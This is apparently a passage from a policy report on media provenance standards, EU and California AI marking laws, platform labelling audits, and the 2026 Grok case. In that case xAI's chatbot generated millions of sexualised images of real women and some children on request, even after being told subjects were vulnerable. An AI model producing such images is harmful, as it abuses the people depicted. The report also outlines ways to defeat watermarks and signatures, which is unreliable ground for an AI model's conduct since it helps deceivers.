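| Fingerprint | Software can compute it for any picture, even one with no mark | It needs a large database, and different pictures can match, so a person should check the result |

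*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report by Microsoft researchers, lists 60 combinations of results that a validator might get from checking all three methods. Only 20 justify high confidence. In each of those, either the file has a valid manifest or its watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file.

The second route is of limited use because the hash matches only an exact copy. If a social network has shrunk the picture of Lagos, the hash will not match, though the watermark may still lead to the right manifest. An investigator could use that lead, but Young and colleagues recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results, or at least clearly separate them from the rest.

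### Weaknesses in the specifications

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (April 2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues concluded that C2PA was promising but not ready for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. Most of them work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one at the US National Security Agency. They analysed the specifications, tested validators and examined C2PA's programme for certifying products. C2PA does not appear to have replied to the paper directly, but its earlier documents address many of the same points.

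The most serious problem is stolen or misused keys. The organisation that issued a certificate can revoke it, but C2PA does not require validators to check whether it has. After Horshack's demonstration, Nikon suspended its C2PA service. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that existing users could still sign pictures if they didn't connect their cameras to Nikon's online service. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's validator still reported a forged picture as valid. Another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation.

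C2PA made the check optional to protect privacy, since an online check can reveal which certificate somebody is looking at. It recommends that the signing tool store evidence in the manifest that the certificate was valid at signing. That evidence cannot reveal a theft that nobody has noticed yet. Golaszewski and colleagues want C2PA to require the check and let validators download lists of revoked certificates. They argue that these lists, which C2PA forbids, protect privacy better than online checks.

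An attacker can also replace the timestamp, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. Getting a new timestamp for the same file could presumably make an old flood look like today's. C2PA treats a timestamp as proof that the file existed by a certain date, and lets people add one later because cameras often work offline. The researchers propose including a timestamped statement in the signed data.

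Some records stop passing validation even though nobody has changed the file. For example, a picture from a pilot project run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later. Under C2PA, a manifest stays valid after its certificate expires if somebody added a trusted timestamp before then, but timestamps are optional. This matters for election records, some of which US law requires officials to keep for 22 months.

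The specifications also let a signer exclude parts of a file from the hash, for instance so that a photographer can later delete her location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone excluded the location, and when the researchers changed it, a validator displayed the false location without a warning. They suggest using extra signatures to record such deletions. C2PA promises only to detect changes outside the excluded parts, so the researchers are holding it to a stricter standard than its own. Still, a viewer who sees a location next to a valid signature will probably assume that the signature covers it.

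Validators can disagree about the same file partly because they follow different versions of the rules. Since version 2.3, C2PA's specification has allowed signing tools to record which version they used, but hasn't required it. Golaszewski and colleagues want C2PA to require consistent results across validators.

The researchers also say that C2PA certifies products based largely on what their makers say about them, without examining the source code or testing how the products work. By contrast, the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* describes the programme as confirming that products create, sign and read manifests correctly. C2PA requires makers to sign a legal agreement and provide evidence, and it sets security requirements for tools that create manifests. The researchers found no security requirements for validators and recommend independent audits.

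Google and C2PA have acted on some of these suggestions, in the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the C2PA specification. But version 2.4, published in April 2026, addressed none of the remaining concerns, according to Golaszewski and colleagues.

### What Microsoft found

Researchers at Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, are more optimistic about the standard. But Young and colleagues describe several attacks that better specifications alone would not stop.

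In one attack, someone makes a real photograph of a protest look fake by using an AI tool to erase a piece of litter from it. The tool correctly records an AI edit in the manifest, but if a platform then shows only an "AI" label, viewers may dismiss the whole picture. Young and colleagues suggest showing viewers the original picture and the area that changed.

Signing on a personal computer is another weakness, because the owner controls every program on the machine and can make a signing tool accept false statements. Phones protect their signing tools better. Young and colleagues recommend secure hardware, along with the certificates introduced in version 2.3 that record how secure the signing device was. Apps still have no agreed way to explain these security levels to users.

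Public watermark detectors let an attacker test altered pictures until he learns how to remove or copy the watermark. Using several watermarks or separate keys makes this harder. Young and colleagues still expect government hackers and organised criminals to be able to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints.

### Tools that never sign

None of these fixes helps against an offshore tool that never signs anything. A signature can reveal tampering only in a file that was signed. If a nudify site in Belize adds no manifest or watermark, a validator will correctly report that it found neither. A fingerprint can't recover a manifest either, because the site never stored one in a database.

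C2PA describes its standard as opt-in, and a provider may have commercial reasons not to use it. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) argues that marks may discourage people from using a tool, so providers may need outside pressure to add them. It cites reports that OpenAI decided in 2024 not to watermark ChatGPT's text partly because it might lose users. Some governments now require marking, but that puts little pressure on the site in Belize.

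Open-weight models add to the problem because a user can run one without adding any mark. Software that looks for signs of AI in the picture itself may then be the only automatic test left. Young and colleagues speculate that the best detectors might be about 95% accurate on undisguised pictures from known generators, but they cite research in which off-the-shelf detectors did much worse. They also warn that people will trust a good detector more, so its mistakes may do more damage.

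### What a missing mark means

A missing mark is evidence that a picture is genuine only if most AI-made pictures carry one. Suppose 20% of the pictures on a platform are AI-made, 33% of those carry a readable mark, and no camera-made picture carries one. Out of 1,000 pictures, 200 are AI-made, and 66 of those have the mark. The other 134 are among the 934 unmarked pictures, so an unmarked picture still has about a 14% chance of being AI-made.

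In general, if a is the share of pictures that are AI-made and m is the share of those that carry a readable mark, the chance that an unmarked picture is AI-made is

a(1 − m) / (1 − am)

| Share of AI-made pictures with a readable mark | Chance that an unmarked picture is AI-made, if 20% of all pictures are | The same, if 50% of all pictures are |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 50% |
| 33% | 14% | 40% |
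| 95% | 1% | 5% |

At a 33% marking rate, a missing mark barely changes a viewer's initial estimate of 20%. At 95%, it seems to be good evidence that the picture is genuine, but the formula assumes that every AI-made picture is equally likely to be marked. People who want to deceive others will choose tools that don't mark their pictures.

Suppose 10 of the 200 AI-made pictures are deceptive, and none of those 10 is marked. Raising the share of AI-made pictures that carry marks from 33% to 95% cuts the number of unmarked pictures from 934 to 810, so the deceptive ones rise from 1.1% to 1.2% of unmarked pictures. An unmarked picture is then slightly more likely to be a deceptive fake, even though viewers have more reason to think it came from a camera.

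Marks may be more useful for measuring AI content across a whole platform. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, compare this to testing wastewater to track a disease without diagnosing anyone. A regulator could use these measurements to track output from the large companies that mark their content, but would miss content from tools that don't mark it.

### Certifying genuine pictures instead

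Another approach is to certify genuine pictures and treat the rest with suspicion. This doesn't require the site in Belize to cooperate, just as Gmail can refuse unauthenticated email without the sender's help. Google, Nikon, Leica and Canon already sell phones or cameras that can sign pictures. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026), who also co-wrote the Microsoft report, expects that platforms could soon flag or prioritise media with a verified origin.

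Susser and colleagues point out that a platform that wants to deter people from removing manifests has to treat a missing one as suspicious. That is fair only if nearly everyone signs their pictures. The blogger Goedecke makes a similar argument and adds that manifests take up tens or hundreds of kilobytes per file, a large expense for a social network that stores billions of pictures.

If a platform distrusted every picture without a certificate, most of the pictures it distrusted would at first be genuine. Suppose 80 of the 800 camera-made pictures in the example have certificates, and none of the 200 AI-made ones do. The platform would distrust 720 genuine pictures and 200 AI-made ones, so 78% of the distrusted pictures would be genuine. Even if 90% of camera-made pictures had certificates, 80 of the 280 distrusted pictures would be genuine.

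People with old phones or no internet connection would be more likely to be left without certificates, and one of them may have the only film of a massacre. A device that signs offline may also get a lower security level, which could make viewers trust its pictures less. Young and colleagues therefore want secure signing to be widely available in places with poor internet access. They also warn that as manifests become common, viewers may grow more sceptical of pictures without them.

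C2PA says it does not want to create a two-tier system, but its explainer's answer to whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials begins with "Maybe". The World Privacy Forum, a research group, also warns that missing metadata can reduce trust in a picture.

Provenance records can also threaten anonymity. The core standard does not require a photographer's name, but a manifest can include the time, place and details of the device, which might be enough for the police to identify someone who filmed them. C2PA gives the example of a human rights group that removes such details from a witness's video and signs the edited version. This requires a group that both the witness and viewers trust. If she posts the video herself without a manifest, a platform that favours certified media may show it to fewer people, and an official who denies the events can point to the missing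 certificate.

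## Whether AI marks and labels survive between services

A viewer learns that AI made a picture only if the generator marks it, the mark stays in the file, and the platform reads the mark and shows a label. In Europe and the United States, this process was mostly voluntary until August 2026, when the EU and California began to require parts of it.

### Marking and labelling under EU law

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks in AI output. The marks must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible. Deployers must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

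The marking duty does not cover tools that only help with standard editing, and Reed Smith notes that the Commission's guidelines also exclude translations, computer code and short outputs. Deepfakes generated before 2 August 2026 need no label, so many unlabelled ones can lawfully stay online.

Both duties began on that date, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking, so by early December the marking duty had applied to most familiar generators for only a few days. Providers that ignore it risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) reports that Poland opened the EU's first fully established national enforcement office for AI on 28 October, and that common technical standards for marking are still unfinished.

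### The code of practice and who signed it

The Act does not name a marking method. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026 to fill that gap, with one section for providers and another for deployers. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes what providers who sign it must do:

- Use at least two layers of marking for most content, because no single method meets all the Act's requirements. Signed metadata, such as a C2PA manifest, can be one layer and a watermark the other.
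- Watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words.
- Offer a tool that detects their own marks, generally free of charge.
- By 2 February 2027, make it possible to check a file for watermarks without running every company's detector in turn.

Shared watermark detection could help platforms a lot, because a watermark often survives when a platform removes the metadata. In October 2025, neither OpenAI nor Google let the public use its watermark detector. Google has since worked with OpenAI, Apple, NVIDIA and others, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026).

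By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the code, and 103 of them had signed the section for providers. The signatories include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux image models. The European Commission's list does not include X, xAI, TikTok, Midjourney, Amazon, Apple or Adobe. It also omits Stability AI and Alibaba, whose open-weight models people used for many of the fake nudes on the 4chan board.

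A company that hasn't signed must still obey Article 50, and it may well mark its output. Adobe, for instance, helped create C2PA. But non-signatories have to prove compliance in some other way, and Reed Smith expects authorities to send them more requests for information. Signatories may get lower fines if they break the rules, but that matters little to an offshore provider that doesn't expect to pay a fine.

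### California's law

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026. It requires makers of AI generators to put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems produce, but not in text. According to TechInformed, the mark must identify the company, the system and its version, and the time of creation, where feasible. The maker must also give users a free tool for checking whether its system made a file. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a company that ignored the law for a year could owe about $1.8 million.

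At first, the law covered only generators with more than a million monthly users. A new law, SB 1000, removed that threshold on 30 September with immediate effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The original law now covers any generator publicly accessible in California, including small foreign ones from which the state would have trouble collecting a penalty.

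The act has a better chance of reaching foreign apps that license an American model. The model's maker must require licensees to keep the marking feature, and must revoke a licence if it learns that the licensee has disabled the feature. The act originally gave the maker 96 hours to revoke the licence, and SB 1000, as it stood in August, would have cut that to 72.

From January 2027, large platforms must detect provenance data in the content they distribute, tell users about it, and let them inspect it, according to LexBlog. As legislators passed it in 2025, the law also bars platforms from knowingly removing such data where keeping it is technically feasible.

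| Duty | Who has it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU: label deepfakes and some text | Deployers | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| EU: mark output | Providers of systems new to the market since 2 August 2026 | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| EU: mark output | Providers of older systems | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| EU code: make watermark detectors work together | Providers that have signed | Due by 2 February 2027 |
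| California: add hidden marks and offer a checking tool | Makers of generators | In force since August 2026 |
| California: detect provenance data and show it to users | Large platforms | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| California: do not knowingly offer systems that omit the marks | Sites that host downloadable models | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| California: offer provenance records on new devices | Makers of cameras and phones | Starts on 1 January 2028 |

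### Tests on social networks

To test what platforms do with marked content, reporters for The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. They confirmed that the video's manifest recorded that it was made with generative AI, then posted it on eight platforms with the default settings.

All eight platforms removed the manifest. Only YouTube labeled the video, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to open. TikTok and LinkedIn had promised to label AI video but did not label this one. Not all of the platforms had promised to label video. Meta, for example, had promised to use C2PA records only for images. A single video also can't show how often platforms fail.

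Indicator ran a much larger test in autumn 2025. Over three weeks, its journalists published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Indicator repeated the test on the same five platforms in 2026, with more than 200 images and videos it made using tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Platform | Share labelled in 2026 | Change since 2025 |
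|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Up |
| Pinterest | 67% | Up from 55% |
| YouTube | About 50% | Up |
| TikTok | About a third | Up |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | No increase |

The two audits are only roughly comparable. Whether a platform labelled a post depended on the tool that made it and the device used to upload it, so a different mix of tools could change the percentages even if the platforms had changed nothing. Google had also begun adding C2PA records more consistently, which would raise the scores of platforms that read them.

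TikTok seems to have improved, though. In 2025 it labelled only the AI videos made with its own tool. The 2026 test used only other companies' tools, and TikTok labelled about a third of the posts.

Indicator did both audits before the EU's marking duty began, so they measure what companies did voluntarily. A repeat in 2027 would be a much better test of the new laws.

### Where marks and labels fail

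Some files never get a mark. In 2025 the version of Sora for software developers added neither a manifest nor a visible watermark, so an app built on it could produce unmarked videos. Meta's AI site did not seem to add C2PA records in 2026, even though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. New laws in the EU and California require the generator's maker to add a mark.

Other files lose their mark before reaching the viewer. The eight platforms in the *Post*'s test removed the manifest themselves, and Mantzarlis found that saving a video to a laptop before uploading it could also remove it. The EU's guidelines only encourage platforms to preserve marks. California's stronger rule prohibits removing them, but it can't restore marks lost before the upload.

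A platform may also receive a mark but not show it to users. In Indicator's first audit, Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, which should have been the easiest for them to recognise. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. From January, large platforms in California will have to show users this data.

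Finally, platforms may put a label where few people look. For *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, Kuipers (2025) collected more than 12,000 videos with AI-related hashtags from TikTok and YouTube Shorts. Most of YouTube's labels were in the expanded description, as in the *Post*'s test. YouTube also labelled many videos that did not need it under its own rules, while TikTok missed many that did. On TikTok, creators had added most of the labels themselves. Creators who use a hashtag such as "#aiart" are already fairly open about using AI, so the sample probably makes voluntary labelling look more common than it is.

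### Content from tools that do not mark

All these tests used AI content that was fairly easy to identify. Indicator's second audit, for instance, used tools from three large companies that have promised to mark their output. An offshore nudify site or a modified open-weight model may produce content with no mark for a platform to detect.

Suppose a platform labels 67% of AI content from tools that mark their output, the best rate in the 2026 audit, and nothing from other tools. If 40% of deceptive fakes come from tools that mark, the platform labels about 27% of them. If only 10% do, it labels about 7%. Even a platform that never missed a mark would label only 40% or 10%. The 40% and 10% shares are invented, but they show why better labelling by platforms has a limited effect on fakes from tools that don't mark their output.

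Some people who want to deceive others will still use a popular generator because it is convenient or makes better videos, and marking can catch those who don't bother to remove the mark. But marks can be easy to remove. Websites that erase Sora's visible watermark appeared soon after its release.

California's rule for sites that host models may help with open-weight models. From January 2027, these sites must not knowingly let Californians download a generative AI system that doesn't add the required marks (Mayer Brown, 2025). California can enforce this against a site like Hugging Face much more easily than against an anonymous developer abroad. But the rule applies only when the site knows the marks are missing, and it can't affect copies that people already have. Users can also disable the marking after they download a system. The original Stable Diffusion software, for example, added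 its watermark with a few lines of code that anyone could delete.

### What labels do to viewers' beliefs

When the EU tested designs for its official AI icon in several member states, people noticed and understood the icon significantly better if it included a word such as "modified". The code of practice therefore offers icons with text. It also requires deployers to place a label where people will see it without clicking.

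Once people notice a label, they generally understand it. The *Post* cites research by Gamage and Bandara in which people understood from labels that content was fake. Labels can also make people doubt accurate information. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain news headlines, some labeled as AI-written. The label made people rate a headline as less accurate whether it was true or false, and even if a human had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labeling a headline false.

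AI-made content can still influence people who know that AI made it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. The arguments moved their views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone believed the label naming the author as an AI or a human, but the label did not significantly change how persuasive the argument was. This may be reasonable, since an argument can be sound whoever wrote it.

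A fake video isn't evidence that the event it shows happened. Yet in experiments by the psychologists Clark and Lewandowsky, many people who saw a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing still let it influence their judgement of that person, even when they believed a warning that it was fake. A label may therefore do little for a woman shown in a fake nude, whose classmates may already know the picture isn't real, and she needs the platform to remove it.

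Outside the laboratory, labels don't seem to put many viewers off. Kuipers found only small differences in likes, comments and shares between videos with and without an AI label. Labelled TikTok videos had a higher median number of views, but this may be because creators who label their videos are more popular.

Labels on some fakes might also make unlabeled fakes more believable. The best-known evidence comes from fact-checkers' warnings on news headlines rather than from AI labels. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines in an experiment with 5,271 people. The warnings modestly reduced belief in those headlines. But people who saw them rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate than did a control group that saw no warnings, apparently because they assumed that somebody had checked the rest.

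AI labels could have the same effect, particularly on a platform where viewers see them often enough to expect them. Viewers would then be more likely to believe an unmarked fake from an offshore tool because other companies' content is labeled. YouTube's hidden labels probably carry less of this risk because few viewers see them, but that also means they do little good.

In a second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues asked people which headlines they would share, and the effect disappeared when some true headlines were marked as verified by fact-checkers. People could then tell that an unmarked headline had not been checked. A platform could similarly tell users that a missing AI label means only that the platform found no mark.

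## The Grok image case of 2026

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on X, to make millions of sexualised pictures, many of them of real women. By the end of January, several governments, American officials and Apple had pressed the company to stop, and it had changed the product more than once. The case helps show which kinds of pressure work, although their effects are hard to separate because they came at about the same time.

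### How people made the images

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owned X at the time. In 2025 it launched an image and video generator, Grok Imagine, with a "spicy mode" for adult content. Fortune (2026) reports that in late December, Grok's own account on X began granting large numbers of requests to alter photos that other people had posted. A user could ask it to put a woman in a bikini, and it posted the result publicly. According to AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated*, simple requests worked, and users didn't need to get around any safeguards.

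Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok’s account between then and 8 January, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days.

There are two main estimates of how many images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and put the share at 65%, or just over 3 million, but it also counted men and children. Its definition included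 people in swimwear or underwear. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that CCDH did not look at the requests, so some of the pictures may show invented people.

CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which suggests about 23,000 in total. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The images produced by Grok's own app and website were much more explicit and included full nudity and sexual acts, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). People made them in private, and nobody seems to have published a comparable count.

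### January 2026

| Date | Pressure on the company | State of the product |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X and gives it until 9 January to explain itself | No restriction |
| 6 January | The European Commission and officials in France, India, Malaysia and Brazil have condemned Grok | Users can still get bikini pictures |
| 8–9 January | Ofcom's deadline arrives; three US senators ask Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps | X limits the Grok account's image-making to paying users |
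| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok | No new announcement |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | No new announcement |
| 14 January | California's attorney general announces an investigation | X announces limits on images of real people in revealing clothing |
| 16 January | California sends a cease-and-desist letter | No new announcement |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation | No new announcement |
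| By 30 January | Apple has threatened to remove the Grok app | Apple has approved a revised version |

The first restriction, a paywall, mostly changed who could make the images. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of them before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had kept making images at the same rate, the paywall would have cut the total by about 78%.

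*Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes both parts of the 14 January announcement. The Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user. X would also geoblock users from generating such pictures where they were illegal, whether through the account or through Grok inside X.

Apple said nothing in public at the time. Its role became known in April, when NBC News obtained a letter Apple had sent to the senators. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* dates the letter to 30 January. Apple wrote that it had found both X and Grok in breach of its store rules and had asked for a plan to improve moderation. It rejected a first update because the changes did not go far enough. When the developers resubmitted, Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations"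 but Grok had not. It rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app, then approved a later version, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*.

### Whether the restrictions worked

In late December, about half of the images that AI Forensics sampled from Grok's public account showed people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January, the share had fallen below 10%.

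But the restrictions had obvious gaps. On 15 January the Associated Press found that free users could still alter photos with X's "Edit image" button and in the separate Grok app (PBS News, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, 2026). Four days later, AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. That alone doesn't prove abuse, since adults may lawfully make pornography of invented people. But the researchers also found that users could avoid the new limits by using Grok's website (Desmarais, *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, 2026).

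Reuters ran the most direct test, described in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. Nine reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and each other in clothes and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. On 14–16 January it complied with 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had warned it that the person was vulnerable. On 27–28 January it complied with 29 of 43. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but in a test this small the drop could easily be chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests, so xAI could presumably have built Grok to refuse them too.

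Apple had approved the revised Grok app by 30 January, within days of the second Reuters test. Either the app improved very quickly, or Apple's standard was much lower than the reporters'.

Removing existing images was a separate task. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January.

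In April NBC News still found dozens of sexualised pictures and videos of real people that users had posted on X over the previous month. Users now asked Grok to show people in towels, sports bras or tight costumes instead of bikinis. But Grok no longer seemed to fulfil explicit requests to undress someone, and NBC saw no obvious pictures of children, according to iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that *WIRED* found explicit images of famous women on Grok's own site later in the year, and that xAI removed the links *WIRED* had found.

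### Which pressure changed the product

Bad publicity came first, but the company initially had reason to welcome the attention. On 6 January X's head of product announced record engagement, without mentioning the images. Indicator counted at least 30 celebratory messages about Grok that Musk posted or reshared on 7 and 8 January. Giving up some of this traffic was part of C, the cost of complying in the deterrence condition. Publicity probably mattered more through its effect on others, since Ofcom and Apple both acted after news reports.

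X introduced the paywall, its first restriction, just as Ofcom's deadline arrived, so Ofcom's request would explain the timing well. But the paywall was an odd response to a regulator, because a fake nude is no more lawful when a subscriber makes it. The company said it could hold paying users accountable.

The Asian blocks came after the paywall, so they cannot have caused it, though officials in Malaysia had already complained. The blocks may have contributed to the restrictions of 14 January. Those restrictions benefited the company, because Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks afterwards. Indonesia later lifted its block too, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026).

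The published parts of Apple's letter do not date its warnings, so they don't show whether Apple prompted the public restrictions. Apple may have prompted both if it contacted the company in the first week of January, but it prompted neither if it did so after 14 January. Some reporters give Apple most of the credit, and MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* calls it the "instigator" of the changes.

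The case that Apple brought about changes is stronger for the separate Grok app. The January announcements mostly didn't cover that app, and Ofcom had no power over illegal images that people created there. Apple refused to approve new versions until the developer made changes. But California's letter also covered Grok, so Apple wasn't the only one pressing for changes.

The form of the restrictions also hints at why the company imposed them. Geoblocking pictures only where they are illegal looks like a response to governments, because Apple's content rules don't vary with local law in that way. The worldwide limit on the Grok account went further than Ofcom could require, since British law does not control what people in other countries see. Apple's rules or fear for the company's reputation would explain that limit better, although the company may have found one setting easier to run.

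Even the order of events is less certain than the table suggests. X made its second announcement late on 14 January, but AI Forensics' sample from 13–14 January already contained far fewer revealing images, and the European Commission had referred to "additional measures" before X announced them. X had probably begun restricting Grok earlier. If so, California's investigation, also announced on 14 January, came too late to be the main cause.

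iDrop News has a different explanation, that the flood slowed mainly because the novelty wore off. That could account for a fall in the number of images. It is a weaker explanation for the fall in the share showing minimal clothing, unless the people who lost interest were mostly those making such pictures.

Outsiders cannot say which threat was decisive without dated messages between Apple and the company, or some account of the company's internal discussions. No similar product faced only one of these pressures, so there is no case to compare. The threats may also have worked together. A company might ignore Indonesia or argue with Ofcom, but find it much harder to do both while Apple is holding up its app.

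### The formal investigations

X restricted Grok within four days of Ofcom's first message and again within ten days. Nearly 11 months after opening its investigation, Ofcom does not appear to have issued even a provisional decision.

On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had found that accounts that had not proved their age could access some of the pornography behind X's age checks. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of the case without making any findings on it. The investigation therefore led to a change in the service, but Ofcom said the problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom aimed to publish another update before the end of the year and had apparently not done so by early December.

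Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigation on 3 February, covering xAI as well as X. The regulator is examining whether the companies used people's personal data lawfully and had proper safeguards against harmful images. Data protection law may therefore apply to the separate Grok app, which the Online Safety Act does not cover.

The European Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok, and whether it sent the Commission a risk report before adding Grok's functions to X (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission had announced no decision by early December, and on 3 December Vergnolle (2026) still treated the outcome as open in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. The Commission took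 two years to fine X €120 million in its earlier case, so this pace is not unusually slow.

Vergnolle explains why a decision would still matter. None of the three annual risk reports X has published assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission agrees, large platforms would have to assess AI features like Grok before launching them. X's own restrictions create no such duty, and the company could loosen them at any time.

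### What a small offshore site lacks

X had an Irish company, staff, advertisers and subscribers in the places where officials were complaining, and two apps in Apple's store. It could also comply without giving up much, because undressing people in images was one use of a much larger product. A nudify site with no app or foreign office has far less to lose from any of these pressures, and it can't remove the feature without closing.

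X's size also protected it. Apple let the Grok developer keep submitting new versions, but that same month it removed 28 smaller apps after researchers sent it a list. In their letter, the three senators complained that Apple and Google had acted much faster against apps for reporting immigration officers (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). A small developer would probably have been removed from the store sooner, but it could have returned under another name more easily than Grok.

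The Grok account also posted its pictures publicly, so researchers could count them within days, and victims could find them and complain. A nudify site normally sends each picture only to the customer who asked for it, so outsiders can estimate how many visitors the site has but cannot count the people in the pictures.
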